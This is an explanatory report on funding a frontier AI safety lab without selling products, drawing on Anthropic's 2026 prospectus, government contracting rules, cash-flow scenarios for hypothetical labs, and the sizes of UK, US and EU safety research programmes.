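# Funding a frontier AI safety lab without consumer products: government contracts, public computing, prizes, advance commitments and sovereign money

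## What non-product revenue is and who pays it

A frontier AI lab trains models close to the most capable in existence, or does research that needs such models and the computing power to run them. A safety lab is an organisation whose stated purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Some safety labs only test or study other companies' models, while others train frontier models themselves, on the theory that nobody can study frontier safety problems without a frontier model.

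Frontier AI labs do expensive work, which they fund mostly with money from investors and from customers who pay for chatbots, coding tools and access to models. Non-product revenue is income that does not come from selling a commercial product to consumers or businesses. Governments are the obvious payers. According to *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026), the US federal government alone spends roughly $150 billion a year on research and development, through more than a dozen kinds of arrangement. Philanthropic foundations also pay, in smaller sums, and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, could do so too.

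### Why a lab would want it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as a lab founded in large part to avoid AI's dangers. The prospectus it published in October 2026 for its stock-market flotation shows how the need for sales puts pressure on such a lab. Customers pay Anthropic largely according to how much they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports from the filing that the company could run low on cash and risk default under its financing agreements if growth falls short. The computing contracts behind those fixed costs are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Anthropic cannot cancel most of them. Holding a model back for three more months of testing therefore delays revenue while the company still has to pay its computing bills.

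The pressure affects features as well as release dates. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home push for it at work. A lab with that strategy has to keep individuals happy even if most of its revenue comes from companies. Investors also add pressure. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot, analysts could judge Anthropic slow and too safe, even if the company believed it had decided correctly.

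Product work can also compete with research inside a single firm. In Newsio's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* (2025), former Meta employees said the company's product unit took computing power and staff from FAIR, its research lab.

Non-product revenue would probably not fix all of this. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so it was not releasing models to meet payroll. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the filing as being about competition: the company claims it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI, and it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A lab funded by governments would still have rivals. It would not depend on customers or lenders, which is a smaller benefit but still worth having.

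*AI safety needs startups* makes a case for keeping customers, arguing that they correct a research programme when they stop paying for what they do not need, whereas a grant-funded group can carry on for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers of a thesis. That seems right for tools that somebody would buy, but it is less convincing for research that benefits the public at large, because the public does not buy it.

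### The kinds of payment

The table lists eight ways a lab can get money or its equivalent. Most of the real examples come from Clancy and colleagues' catalogue. Examples marked "say" are invented.

| Payment | What the payer does | Example | Who bears the loss if the work fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Funds a line of research, up front or as costs arise | The US National Science Foundation funded the Stanford research that produced PageRank, the foundation of Google | The payer |
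| Cost-reimbursement contract | Refunds allowable costs up to a ceiling, sometimes with a fee | Say, an agency covers salaries and computing bills for a study of deception in models | The payer, up to the ceiling |
| Fixed-price contract | Pays an agreed sum for an agreed result, whatever it cost to produce | NASA paid fixed sums to SpaceX and others for development milestones on the way to private spacecraft | The lab |
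| Guaranteed purchase | Commits to buy a set quantity, or to pay a set fee for access | The UK Department of Health pays drug companies a fixed annual fee for access to effective antibiotics | The lab until it can deliver; afterwards the payer bears the risk of low demand |
| Advance market commitment | Makes a binding promise to buy, or subsidise purchases of, a product that meets a specification and does not yet exist | Donors committed $1.5 billion to subsidise purchases of a pneumococcal vaccine | The lab |
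| Prize | Announces a sum for whoever first or best meets a goal | The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private reusable spacecraft that reached 100 km twice in two weeks | Every competitor, including capable ones who come second |
| In-kind compute | Gives computing time instead of money | Say, a national computing centre lets a lab run experiments free of charge | The payer for the machine time, the lab for its staff |
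| Equity | Buys a share of the lab | Google and Amazon hold shares in Anthropic | The investor |

A safety lab that approaches the US government will meet both fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 16.3* (2026), part of the rulebook for federal purchasing, a cost-reimbursement contract includes an estimate of the total cost, which serves as a ceiling that the contractor exceeds at its own risk unless it has approval. Officials may use this type only when they cannot define the requirement, or estimate its cost, well enough for a fixed price, as is the case for much safety research. The contractor also needs an accounting system that can determine the contract's costs, which a twelve-person nonprofit may have to build from scratch.

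A plain cost contract pays no fee, so the lab ends it with its costs covered but no surplus towards next year's computers. The regulation suggests this form for research by nonprofits. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract adds a negotiated fee that does not grow with spending. Under the "completion" form of this contract, the lab normally has to deliver an end product, such as a final report, to earn the whole fee. Under the "term" form, it only has to put in an agreed level of effort for an agreed period.

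A firm-fixed-price contract puts "maximum risk" on the contractor, according to *Subpart 16.2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. If an experiment needs twice the planned computing time, the lab pays for the extra time.

The US government has been moving towards this second type. An executive order of 30 April 2026 states a preference for fixed prices and treats cost reimbursement, even for research, as an exception that the agency head or a delegate must approve (Fuentes, Roth and colleagues, Holland & Knight, 2026). Agencies had until 15 July to update their rules, according to Redstone GCI's *Fixed-Price Contracting Returns as the Default for Federal Contractors*. A lab that plans to use cost-reimbursed contracts should therefore expect to explain why a fixed price won't work, and should allow time for approval.

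### Push, pull and the risk of failure

Economists sort these payments by what triggers them. Push funding pays for effort before or during the work, through grants, cost-reimbursement contracts and free computing time. Pull funding pays for results after delivery, through prizes and advance market commitments. A fixed-price contract that pays only on delivery works like pull funding, even though the parties sign it before the work starts.

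Sayed and Snyder (2026), in *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, a preliminary draft, put the difference into a small model. A firm knows its research cost *c* and its probability of success *p*; the funder knows neither. The funder offers a payment *R* for trying and a further payment *x* for succeeding. The firm takes part if

*R* + *p* · *x* ≥ *c*.

If a funder offers only a push payment *R*, every firm whose cost is below *R* joins, even if it privately thinks its idea is hopeless. If the funder offers only a pull payment *x*, a firm joins only if its expected winnings cover its cost, which keeps out firms that expect to fail. Sayed and Snyder find that, except in boundary cases, the cheapest scheme always includes some pull funding. They also find that pure push beats pure pull when the funder wants a high chance of success or when few firms could do the work. The second condition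 applies to frontier AI because few firms can do that work.

Their model deliberately leaves out cash, which may decide the matter for a lab. A project that costs $10 million and has a one-in-four chance of success needs a $40 million prize to break even on average. If the money arrives after four years and the lab's backers want 15% a year, the $10 million grows to about $17.5 million and the prize has to be $70 million. The government's expected payout is a quarter of that, $17.5 million. If it had borrowed at 4% and paid for the attempt at the start, it would have spent $11.7 million in the same year's money. These rates are invented, but Clancy and colleagues make the general point that private capital costs more than public borrowing and that the gap compounds with the wait. A three-year wait is realistic. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 inducement prizes,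 of which 12 paid out in full, after a median of three years, and two were never won.

A more basic difficulty is that pull funding needs a clear definition of success. Clancy and colleagues ask whether a funder can state the problem, specify what would count as a solution, and identify the people most likely to find it. They use AI safety as an example of a problem that can be stated but whose solution cannot be specified. A policymaker may know that AI systems pose risks without being able to say what a verifiably safe system would look like, or how to test for one. Under their framework, this rules out advance market commitments and prizes for reaching a fixed target. If the funder can identify capable teams, research contracts and actively managed research programmes look best. If it cannot, the efficient choice is a prize for whoever performs best.

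*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) proposes rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for major safety breakthroughs. Before offering such a reward, someone has to define what counts as a breakthrough. This may be feasible for a narrow piece of the problem, but nobody has managed it for "safe AI".

Free computing time is push funding, but it may not improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models how the price of computing affects safety, assuming that developers trade safety against performance. In the model, subsidizing the more safety-conscious developers does not reliably make the outcome safer when those developers differ only a little from their competitors. This theoretical result concerns competing developers, so it applies much more to a lab that trains frontier models than to one that tests them.

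### Equity is not revenue

Selling shares can fund a lab's research for years without other sales, but it only postpones the need for commercial revenue. Ordinary shares give buyers no contractual right to get their money back, but buyers expect dividends or a higher share price later, and both depend on somebody's belief in future revenue. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion of capital by mid-2026, and its financial success still depends on revenues that comfortably exceed its expenses, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out.

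Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence with investors' money and promised to shield it from commercial pressure. In the forum thread *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc*, a commenter asked whether the founders meant only short-term pressure and intended to profit immensely later. Any lab funded this way should be asked the same question.

Voting rules can limit investors' control. Anthropic's founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, however many shares the public buys. That protects the founders' decisions from shareholders, but the company still needs income. A state that invested and accepted a poor return would be different, because part of its money would in effect be a grant. In a budget, equity belongs under financing, next to the later revenue that will satisfy the investors.

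### When a government buys a chatbot

If a government agency buys 50,000 subscriptions to a lab's chatbot, the lab has sold a product. It must keep the service running, match rivals' features and win the renewal. Yet on a literal reading of the definition, this is non-product revenue, because no consumer or business has paid.

American purchasing rules make nearly the same distinction. Officials must normally buy commercial products and services at a fixed price, and they may not use cost-reimbursement contracts for them. An agency therefore cannot reimburse the lab's research costs as part of a chatbot purchase, so the lab has to fund research from its margin on each subscription, as it would with consumers. The classification depends on what the lab delivers. A study of how a model fails, done for one agency, is research, but a testing service that the lab also sells to companies from a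 price list may count as commercial. The lab should settle that service's status before counting on cost reimbursement.

### How a payer changes a lab

A lab is dependent on a payer if it could not survive, or could not keep its programme, without that payer's money. Commercial labs face this problem too. For example, two business customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Mission drift is a gradual change in what an organisation works on or permits, caused by what its payers want. It is hard for people inside the organisation to notice. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, as worrying that "it's very easy to rationalize all of these decisions in the moment".

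It is also hard to prove from outside. Ebrahim noticed in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement as it turned from a nonprofit into a business increasingly focused on profits. The timing is suggestive, but a changed sentence on a tax form is weak evidence about what its researchers work on.

A payer can change a lab by four routes: the choice of topics, limits on publication, terms of use, and the threat of withdrawal.

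Choosing research topics is the mildest and most common way funders influence a lab. If a funder defines the problem too narrowly or picks the wrong one, the lab will work diligently on the wrong thing. For example, an agency worried about cyberattacks might pay for cyber evaluations. The lab would hire people to do them, and three years later it would have the staff for little else. This influence can also do good. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that outside funders might ideally support different research from what companies already do.

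Clancy and colleagues note that classified or tightly held information restricts who can do the work and under what oversight. They do not extend the point to publication, but a lab that tests models against classified data is unlikely to be able to publish freely. This is a serious drawback for a safety lab, because a finding that other developers never see does not make their models safer.

Terms of use determine what the payer may do with the lab's models or tools, and what the lab may forbid. Failure First's *AI safety lab independence structural analysis* argues that government money creates a particular conflict because the state becomes both a main source of revenue and a party whose behaviour the lab's rules are supposed to restrain.

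The other three work because the payer could withdraw, even if it never does. Anthropic lists unfavourable treatment in public procurement as a possible consequence of its public positions, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which cites Politico. The article adds that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused certain military uses. A lab is safer with several payers than with one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the safety research group's commitments came from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. But funders who read the same arguments and talk to the same advisers may also leave in the same year, so the number of payers overstates the protection.

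## How much a safety lab needs, and when

Several funders committed about $30 million to FAR.AI. That would fund a small evaluation group for eighteen months, but a lab that trains frontier models would spend it in about thirteen hours. Whether a source of money is large or small depends on the lab, so the table gives yearly budgets for three hypothetical labs.

| Lab | What it does | Staff | Computing | Security | Total |
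| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Tests other companies' models | $13 million (45 people) | $5.5 million | $1.5 million | $20 million |
| B | Trains mid-sized models for research | $150 million (300 people) | $310 million | $40 million | $500 million |
| C | Trains frontier models, serves no customers | $7 billion (3,500 people) | $12 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion |

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per AI chip, Lab A can run about 210 chips all year, Lab B about 12,000 and Lab C about 460,000. The security figures are guesses. Lab A mainly has to protect its unpublished findings and the access that companies give it. Labs B and C also hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

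Real evaluators are about the size of Lab A. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI models can finish on their own, announced in 2024 that it would receive about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, says its budget is £66 million a year, several times Lab A's but well below Lab B's.

Few nonprofits have had Lab B's budget. The Allen Institute for AI, which builds open models, announced $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025, but that money covers five years. Anthropic in its early years is a better comparison. It lost $1.5 billion in 2023, according to Financial Express (2026), and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) puts its revenue that year at $41 million. About $1 billion of the loss was an accounting charge.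 Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares, and it had to record a loss when the notes rose in value. Excluding that charge, the company probably spent a little over half a billion dollars.

In 2023 that was enough to compete at the frontier. Anthropic lost about $2.9 billion in 2024 and $7.7 billion in 2025, excluding the same kind of charge, even as its sales grew. A fixed five-year budget for a frontier lab will probably be wrong by the second year.

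### Lab C is Anthropic without the customers

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, made a frontier lab's accounts public. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, an annual rate of about $17.9 billion. Anthropic runs its computing as one shared pool and does not publish the full split between research and customers, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated it from other lines in the accounts. The table combines that estimate with the operating loss and marketing costs in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

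| Anthropic's operating costs, first half of 2026 | Billion dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Serving paying customers | 2.38 |
| Sales, marketing, partners' fees and free access to Claude | 3.2 |
| Computing for training, research and internal use (at least) | 5.93 |
| Everything else, presumably mostly staff (at most) | 5.5 |
| Total | 17.0 |

A lab that served no users could drop the first two lines. The other two total about $23 billion a year, including $12 billion for computing. Lab C costs a little less because it employs 3,500 people, compared with the roughly 5,300 that Zvi found in the filing. The $2 million per person is Anthropic's "everything else" line divided by its headcount, so it also covers lawyers, offices and any other costs in that line.

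That is probably more than such a lab would have to pay in cash. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the same half-year that it reported an operating loss. A likely reason is that it pays staff partly in shares. A lab whose shares nobody wants would have to offer more cash or find staff who will accept less. If its 3,500 people cost $400,000 each, Lab C would need about $14 billion a year. The $20 billion figure is safer for planning because the price of frontier work keeps rising.

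Anthropic's spending on computing rose sharply within 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that computing took 58% of the company's revenue in the third quarter. On revenue of $16.96 billion, that is about $9.8 billion, more than the company spent on computing in the previous six months. Some of the rise came from customer demand, which exceeded capacity, and Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Lab C would not have needed the computing for customers. But a competitor's research budget probably grew too, and Lab C has to stay close to its competitors' models or its safety findings will concern systems that nobody uses any more.

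A lab of Anthropic's size that stopped selling to customers would save the roughly $11 billion a year it spends on winning and serving them, but lose nearly $33 billion in revenue. Governments and foundations would have to replace the difference, roughly $21 billion a year. Financial Express reports that government contracts brought in under 2% of Anthropic's revenue. On nine months' revenue of $33.2 billion, that is at most about $660 million, enough to fund Lab B for more than a year or Lab C for twelve days.

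### Bills that arrive whether or not the lab uses the machines

By 30 September 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. An amended filing on 10 November raised the figure to $900.9 billion. Neither figure includes a possible $150 billion to $175 billion more under deals without fixed dollar amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the total in the year to September 2027 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

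Many of these contracts require Anthropic to pay a minimum regardless of use. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026) quotes the clause from a draft prospectus: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." A lab that promised to spend $100 million but used only $60 million of computing would still owe the other $40 million.

Suppose Lab B signs such a contract for its $310 million of computing a year, and in the second year a payer that provides $200 million withdraws. Lab B would have $300 million left but owe $310 million for computing, so it would be insolvent even if it dismissed every employee.

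Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If its sales stopped, this money would cover the first year's payments and about half of the second's, not counting salaries. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million shares at $83 each, or about $79 billion before fees. That would cover roughly eight more months of payments at the average rate for late 2027 to 2030.

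Anthropic's customers have promised very little. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and at the end of June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. It is relying on growth to cover its compute payments, which average about $117 billion a year between late 2027 and 2030. Its run rate, the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, was about $81 billion at the end of October (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Anthropic Share Price*).

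Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, because short-term capacity costs more and may not be available. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that if you misjudge the growth in demand by one year, "then you go bankrupt". EconoTimes reports that he plans around a pessimistic scenario, near the 10th percentile, which growth should fall below only about one time in ten.

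A lab without customers avoids part of this risk because it knows roughly how many experiments it wants to run and needs no spare machines for a surge in users. But it has to guess whether a legislature or a foundation will still be funding it in three years, and it has no growing sales to cover the shortfall if it guesses wrong. Shorter contracts offer only limited protection. Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027. At full delivery the deal costs about $3.1 billion a month, so the notice period alone would cost about $9.3 billion, nearly half of Lab C's yearly budget.

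The right to sublet machines might be worth more to a publicly funded lab than to a commercial one. A commercial lab such as Anthropic would most want to sublet when demand for AI had collapsed and nobody else wanted the machines, whereas a lab that lost its government grant after an election might find plenty of takers. The funder could also sign or guarantee the computing contract itself, so that it would bear the loss if it changed its mind.

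### Two labs that sell nothing

Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion from investors in September 2024, when it had about ten employees, according to Reuters, and another $2 billion by April 2025, according to the Financial Times. The company intended to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. That $3 billion would pay for Lab B for six years, or for Lab C for less than two months.

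Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that this comparison is unfair. He said the large companies use much of their computing to serve customers and much of their staff to work on products, so the gap in what remains for research is far smaller than the gap in fundraising. He has a point about staff, but Anthropic's accounts are evidence against his claim about computing. At least two thirds of its computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. That share cost about $5.9 billion, roughly twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in total by the time he spoke. His company cannot win by spending, but it can still succeed if it has a better idea that works at a smaller scale.

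LawZero is a nonprofit funded by donations. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, launched it in Montreal in June 2025 with nearly $30 million from donors including the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It aims to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and to use it as a check on AI systems that do. At Lab A's rate of spending, the money would last eighteen months.

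Investors gave Safe Superintelligence about a hundred times what donors gave LawZero at its launch. Most of the gap is probably because an investor who puts in a billion dollars may get back ten billion, while a donor gets no money back. The labs' different founders and plans account for some of it too.

### Four tests for any source of money

A lab can judge every offer by its amount, timing, certainty and freedom.

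The important amount is the money left for the lab's own programme. A $5 million contract that requires $4 million of new work adds only $1 million to the existing budget, and perhaps less after the lab pays for the proposal and the accountants. Dividing the remainder by the lab's weekly spending shows how many weeks it would fund.

Timing is the gap between paying a bill and receiving the money for it. For computing, the key date is when the lab signs the contract, which may be a year or more before the machines are available. A lab cannot use a prize paid after a successful training run to reserve the chips for that run unless someone lends against the prize.

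The certainty of government funding is harder to judge because governments announce large sums that they have not promised to pay. A contract's ceiling is the most the government may spend under it, and the obligated amount is the part it has legally committed to pay. If an agency announces a $200 million contract but obligates only $2 million, a cautious lab budgets for $2 million. Certainty also depends on how many payers a lab has. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and none provides more than a tenth of its revenue.

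Freedom is the hardest to quantify, so it helps to list decisions the lab might want to make, such as publishing an embarrassing result, turning down a use of its model, changing the research question halfway through, or delaying a release by three months. For each one, the lab should find out whether the payer has to consent, and how much money the lab would lose by going ahead anyway.

### How a lab fails with enough money promised

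Suppose Lab A starts the year with $3 million in the bank and spends $1.7 million a month, or $20.4 million over the year. It has been promised $22.7 million:

- A foundation gives $6 million, half in January and half in July.
- A government agency reimburses $1.3 million of costs a month. The lab expected to start in January, but the agency signs in April and pays each invoice two months after the month ends.
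- A second agency pays $5 million in December for a finished set of tests.

| Month | Received | Spent | Cash at month's end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 3.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| February | 0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| March | 0 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| April | 0 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| May | 0 | 1.7 | −2.5 |
| June | 1.3 | 1.7 | −2.9 |
| July | 4.3 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| August | 1.3 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| September | 1.3 | 1.7 | −1.1 |
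| October | 1.3 | 1.7 | −1.5 |
| November | 1.3 | 1.7 | −1.9 |
| December | 6.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

*Millions of dollars. The agency pays the last $2.6 million the following year.*

The lab misses its payroll in April, even though on paper it ends the year with nearly as much cash as it started with and an agency still owes it $2.6 million. No payer has broken a promise, and the lab has not overspent. Renting no computing from February onwards would delay the missed payroll by only one month, and it would stop the experiments that the agencies are paying for.

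A loan of $2.9 million would have saved the lab, but in April it had a newly signed contract and no approved invoices to show a bank. Starting the year with $5.9 million, about three and a half months of spending, would also have saved it. The lab could reasonably ask a foundation for that reserve, which might be a better use of the foundation's money than another research grant. A reserve covering the same number of months for Lab C would be nearly $6 billion.

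## Selling safety research to governments

Governments pay outside groups for AI safety research, but the programmes with published budgets come to only about $50 million a year, most of it British. That would support two or three evaluation groups the size of Lab A, or run Lab C for 22 hours.

The estimate covers grants and contracts. It excludes what agencies spend on their own staff and machines, as well as general AI research, which is much larger. For example, the *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* from NIST, the US standards agency, lists $56 million for AI in fiscal year 2026. Only about a fifth of that goes to the centre that tests frontier models.

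### British grants and contracts

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research into making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. The fund launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute announced 60 grants that month, including one to LawZero. The average grant is £450,000, which would cover about eleven days of Lab A's spending.

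OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this money, so governments paid at most £21.4 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. Pooling the money makes it harder for one company to steer a grant, but a researcher who hopes for another grant might still hesitate to embarrass a sponsor.

More than 800 teams applied. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their plans and budgets before choosing the winners. An average applicant had at most a 7.5% chance of winning £450,000, so the expected value of applying was at most about £34,000, enough to employ one person at Lab A for eight weeks. Applying is worthwhile if the lab wanted to do the research anyway. If the lab invented the project to suit the call, the grant pays for the extra work and leaves little for anything else.

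In February the UK AI Security Institute said the next round of *The Alignment Project* would open in the summer. By August the project's page listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely". A lab that had hired in the spring, expecting money from the summer round, would have had to find another way to pay those salaries.

The UK AI Security Institute's other grants are smaller. Its *AISI Challenge Fund* offers universities, research bodies and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 per project, from a total of £5 million according to Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*. The institute has also made 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and public systems from AI risks, as it announced in *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

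The UK's AI Security Institute also buys specific pieces of work, and a single award can be larger. In July 2025 it signed a £5 million contract with the UK arm of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, for research and tests of models' cyber and autonomous capabilities. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the award notice from the institute's parent ministry, DSIT, records 18 bidders, 13 of them small or medium-sized. Bids were scored 70% on quality and 20% on price, which helps a specialist lab that cannot undercut a consultancy. But the institute bought through an existing government purchasing system for AI suppliers and never advertised the contract openly, so a lab that wants this kind of work should join such a system before it needs the money.

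Governments also pay for smaller jobs. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) records £720,000 to Mila, a Montreal research institute, for delivering the International AI Safety Report. Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies* records about £64,000 to SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, for that review. AISI had earlier paid £2.3 million for someone to administer a fund for buying outside evaluations, under a contract that lasted just over five months (Contracts Finder, 2025). These jobs provide useful extra income, but a lab cannot plan a research programme around them.

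### The £18 million that moved

The largest British programme is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million effort run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds risky research. The programme's researchers try to write mathematical models of the setting in which an AI system works, state what counts as safe there, and check proofs that the system will stay within those limits. Under the original plan, one group of teams would build the language and tools for this, another would do the machine learning, and others would test the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

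In June 2025 ARIA was looking for a single team to lead the machine learning, with a budget of £18 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). That would have funded Lab A for about fourteen months. ARIA's *Funded projects* says the agency paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Late in 2025 ARIA moved away from its original plan for the machine-learning strand and put more into the tools. It later shifted the main focus of the applications strand to cybersecurity.

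ARIA may have been right to change course, since an agency that funds risky research should drop a plan it no longer believes in. It was also more generous than most funders in paying teams to write proposals. The problem for a lab is that the only published award large enough to fund Lab A for a year depended on a strategy that changed within months. Under the programme's current, more modest call, ARIA expects to fund a small number of projects, may make no awards in a given quarter, and may close the call early.

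### American money

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests frontier models. IFP, a think tank, estimates CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Most of that pays for CAISI's own work. In its model of CAISI's costs, IFP sets contracts and grants at 10% of staff and overhead costs. If the same ratio holds now, outside contractors and grantees get about $1.3 million a year.

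One of CAISI's purchases shows how little each recipient of such money can get. In August 2025 NIST chose five organisations to develop tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, including the consultancy Deloitte and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) gives a ceiling of $3 million for all five, over one year and up to four more. If NIST spent the full amount evenly over five years, each organisation would receive $120,000 a year. NIST may spend much less, because its basic ordering agreements set the terms for future orders without obliging it to place any.

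For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the proposed budget at $28 million. About $3.8 million of the increase would go to research contracts and grants, and $2.1 million to other outside services, so outside researchers would gain more than IFP's ratio implies.

A draft bill from June 2026 would go further and authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. IFP argues that CAISI needs $84 million a year, but by IFP's own ratio only about $7 million of that would be spent outside the agency. A bigger CAISI would be good for AI safety, but it would still buy little from outside labs.

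DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds work on the security of AI in battlefield equipment through a programme called SABER. This work overlaps only partly with safety research, since methods for making a military AI system fail may help people who test chatbots, but DARPA isn't studying whether the system has goals of its own. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, has run programmes on hidden triggers planted in models and on weaknesses of large language models. The National Science Foundation has funded university work on the safety of learning systems, starting with about $11 million of awards in 2023.

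### Brussels and Ottawa

The European Union's AI Act makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for assessing risks from the most capable models. The office has put €9.08 million into outside help with this, in six contracts or "lots", according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms.

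FAR.AI leads the group that won the weapons lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Over three years, the group will hold workshops to work out how an attack might happen, set risk thresholds, build tests, and try to break models' safeguards. SecureBio and SaferAI are partners, and three more organisations are subcontractors. If the lots are of equal size, the six organisations share about €500,000 a year. Split equally, that would give each about a third of what Lab A spends on one employee.

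Canada set up an AI safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That sum also covers the institute's costs, and some Canadian money goes into the Alignment Project, so adding the C$50 million to the Alignment Project's funding would count some money twice.

### Adding it up

The last column of the table gives average yearly spending in dollars, converted at $1.35 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro. Where the agency has not published how long the money must last, the average is based on an assumed period.

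| Programme | Total | Period | Typical award | Who could apply | $ million a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27m, at most £21.4m of it public | 2 years (assumed) | £50,000 to £1m | Researchers in any discipline, from any country | 14 |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £5m | 1 year from April 2026 (assumed) | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities, research bodies, nonprofits | 7 |
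| Cyber and autonomy tests (UK) | £5m | 2 years from July 2025 (assumed) | One contract | Suppliers in a government purchasing system | 3 |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59m | 4 years (assumed) | Varies; £18m offered to one team in 2025 | Teams and individuals | 20 |
| CAISI (US) | About $15m, mostly spent in-house | Fiscal year 2026 | Orders under a shared $3m ceiling | Five chosen contractors, for chemical and biological tests | 1 |
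| SABER (US) | $3.9m in one known contract | 2 years from February 2026 (assumed) | $3.9m | Closed | 2 |
| AI Office tender (EU) | €9.08m | 3 years | About €1.5m a lot | Groups of firms and nonprofits; closed | 3 |
| Total | | | | | About 50 |

A year's revenue from the whole market would fund Lab B for five weeks. No lab will win all of it, but an excellent evaluation group that captured a tenth would earn $5 million a year, a quarter of Lab A's budget.

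The true total is certainly higher, because the table has no figures for IARPA, the National Science Foundation or Canada, and includes only one SABER contract. It also misses classified work, for which agencies don't publish award notices. This omission could grow, because President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security gave instructions to the director of the National Security Agency, whose budget is secret. Classified contracts require staff with security clearances, and a small lab with many foreign researchers may have none.

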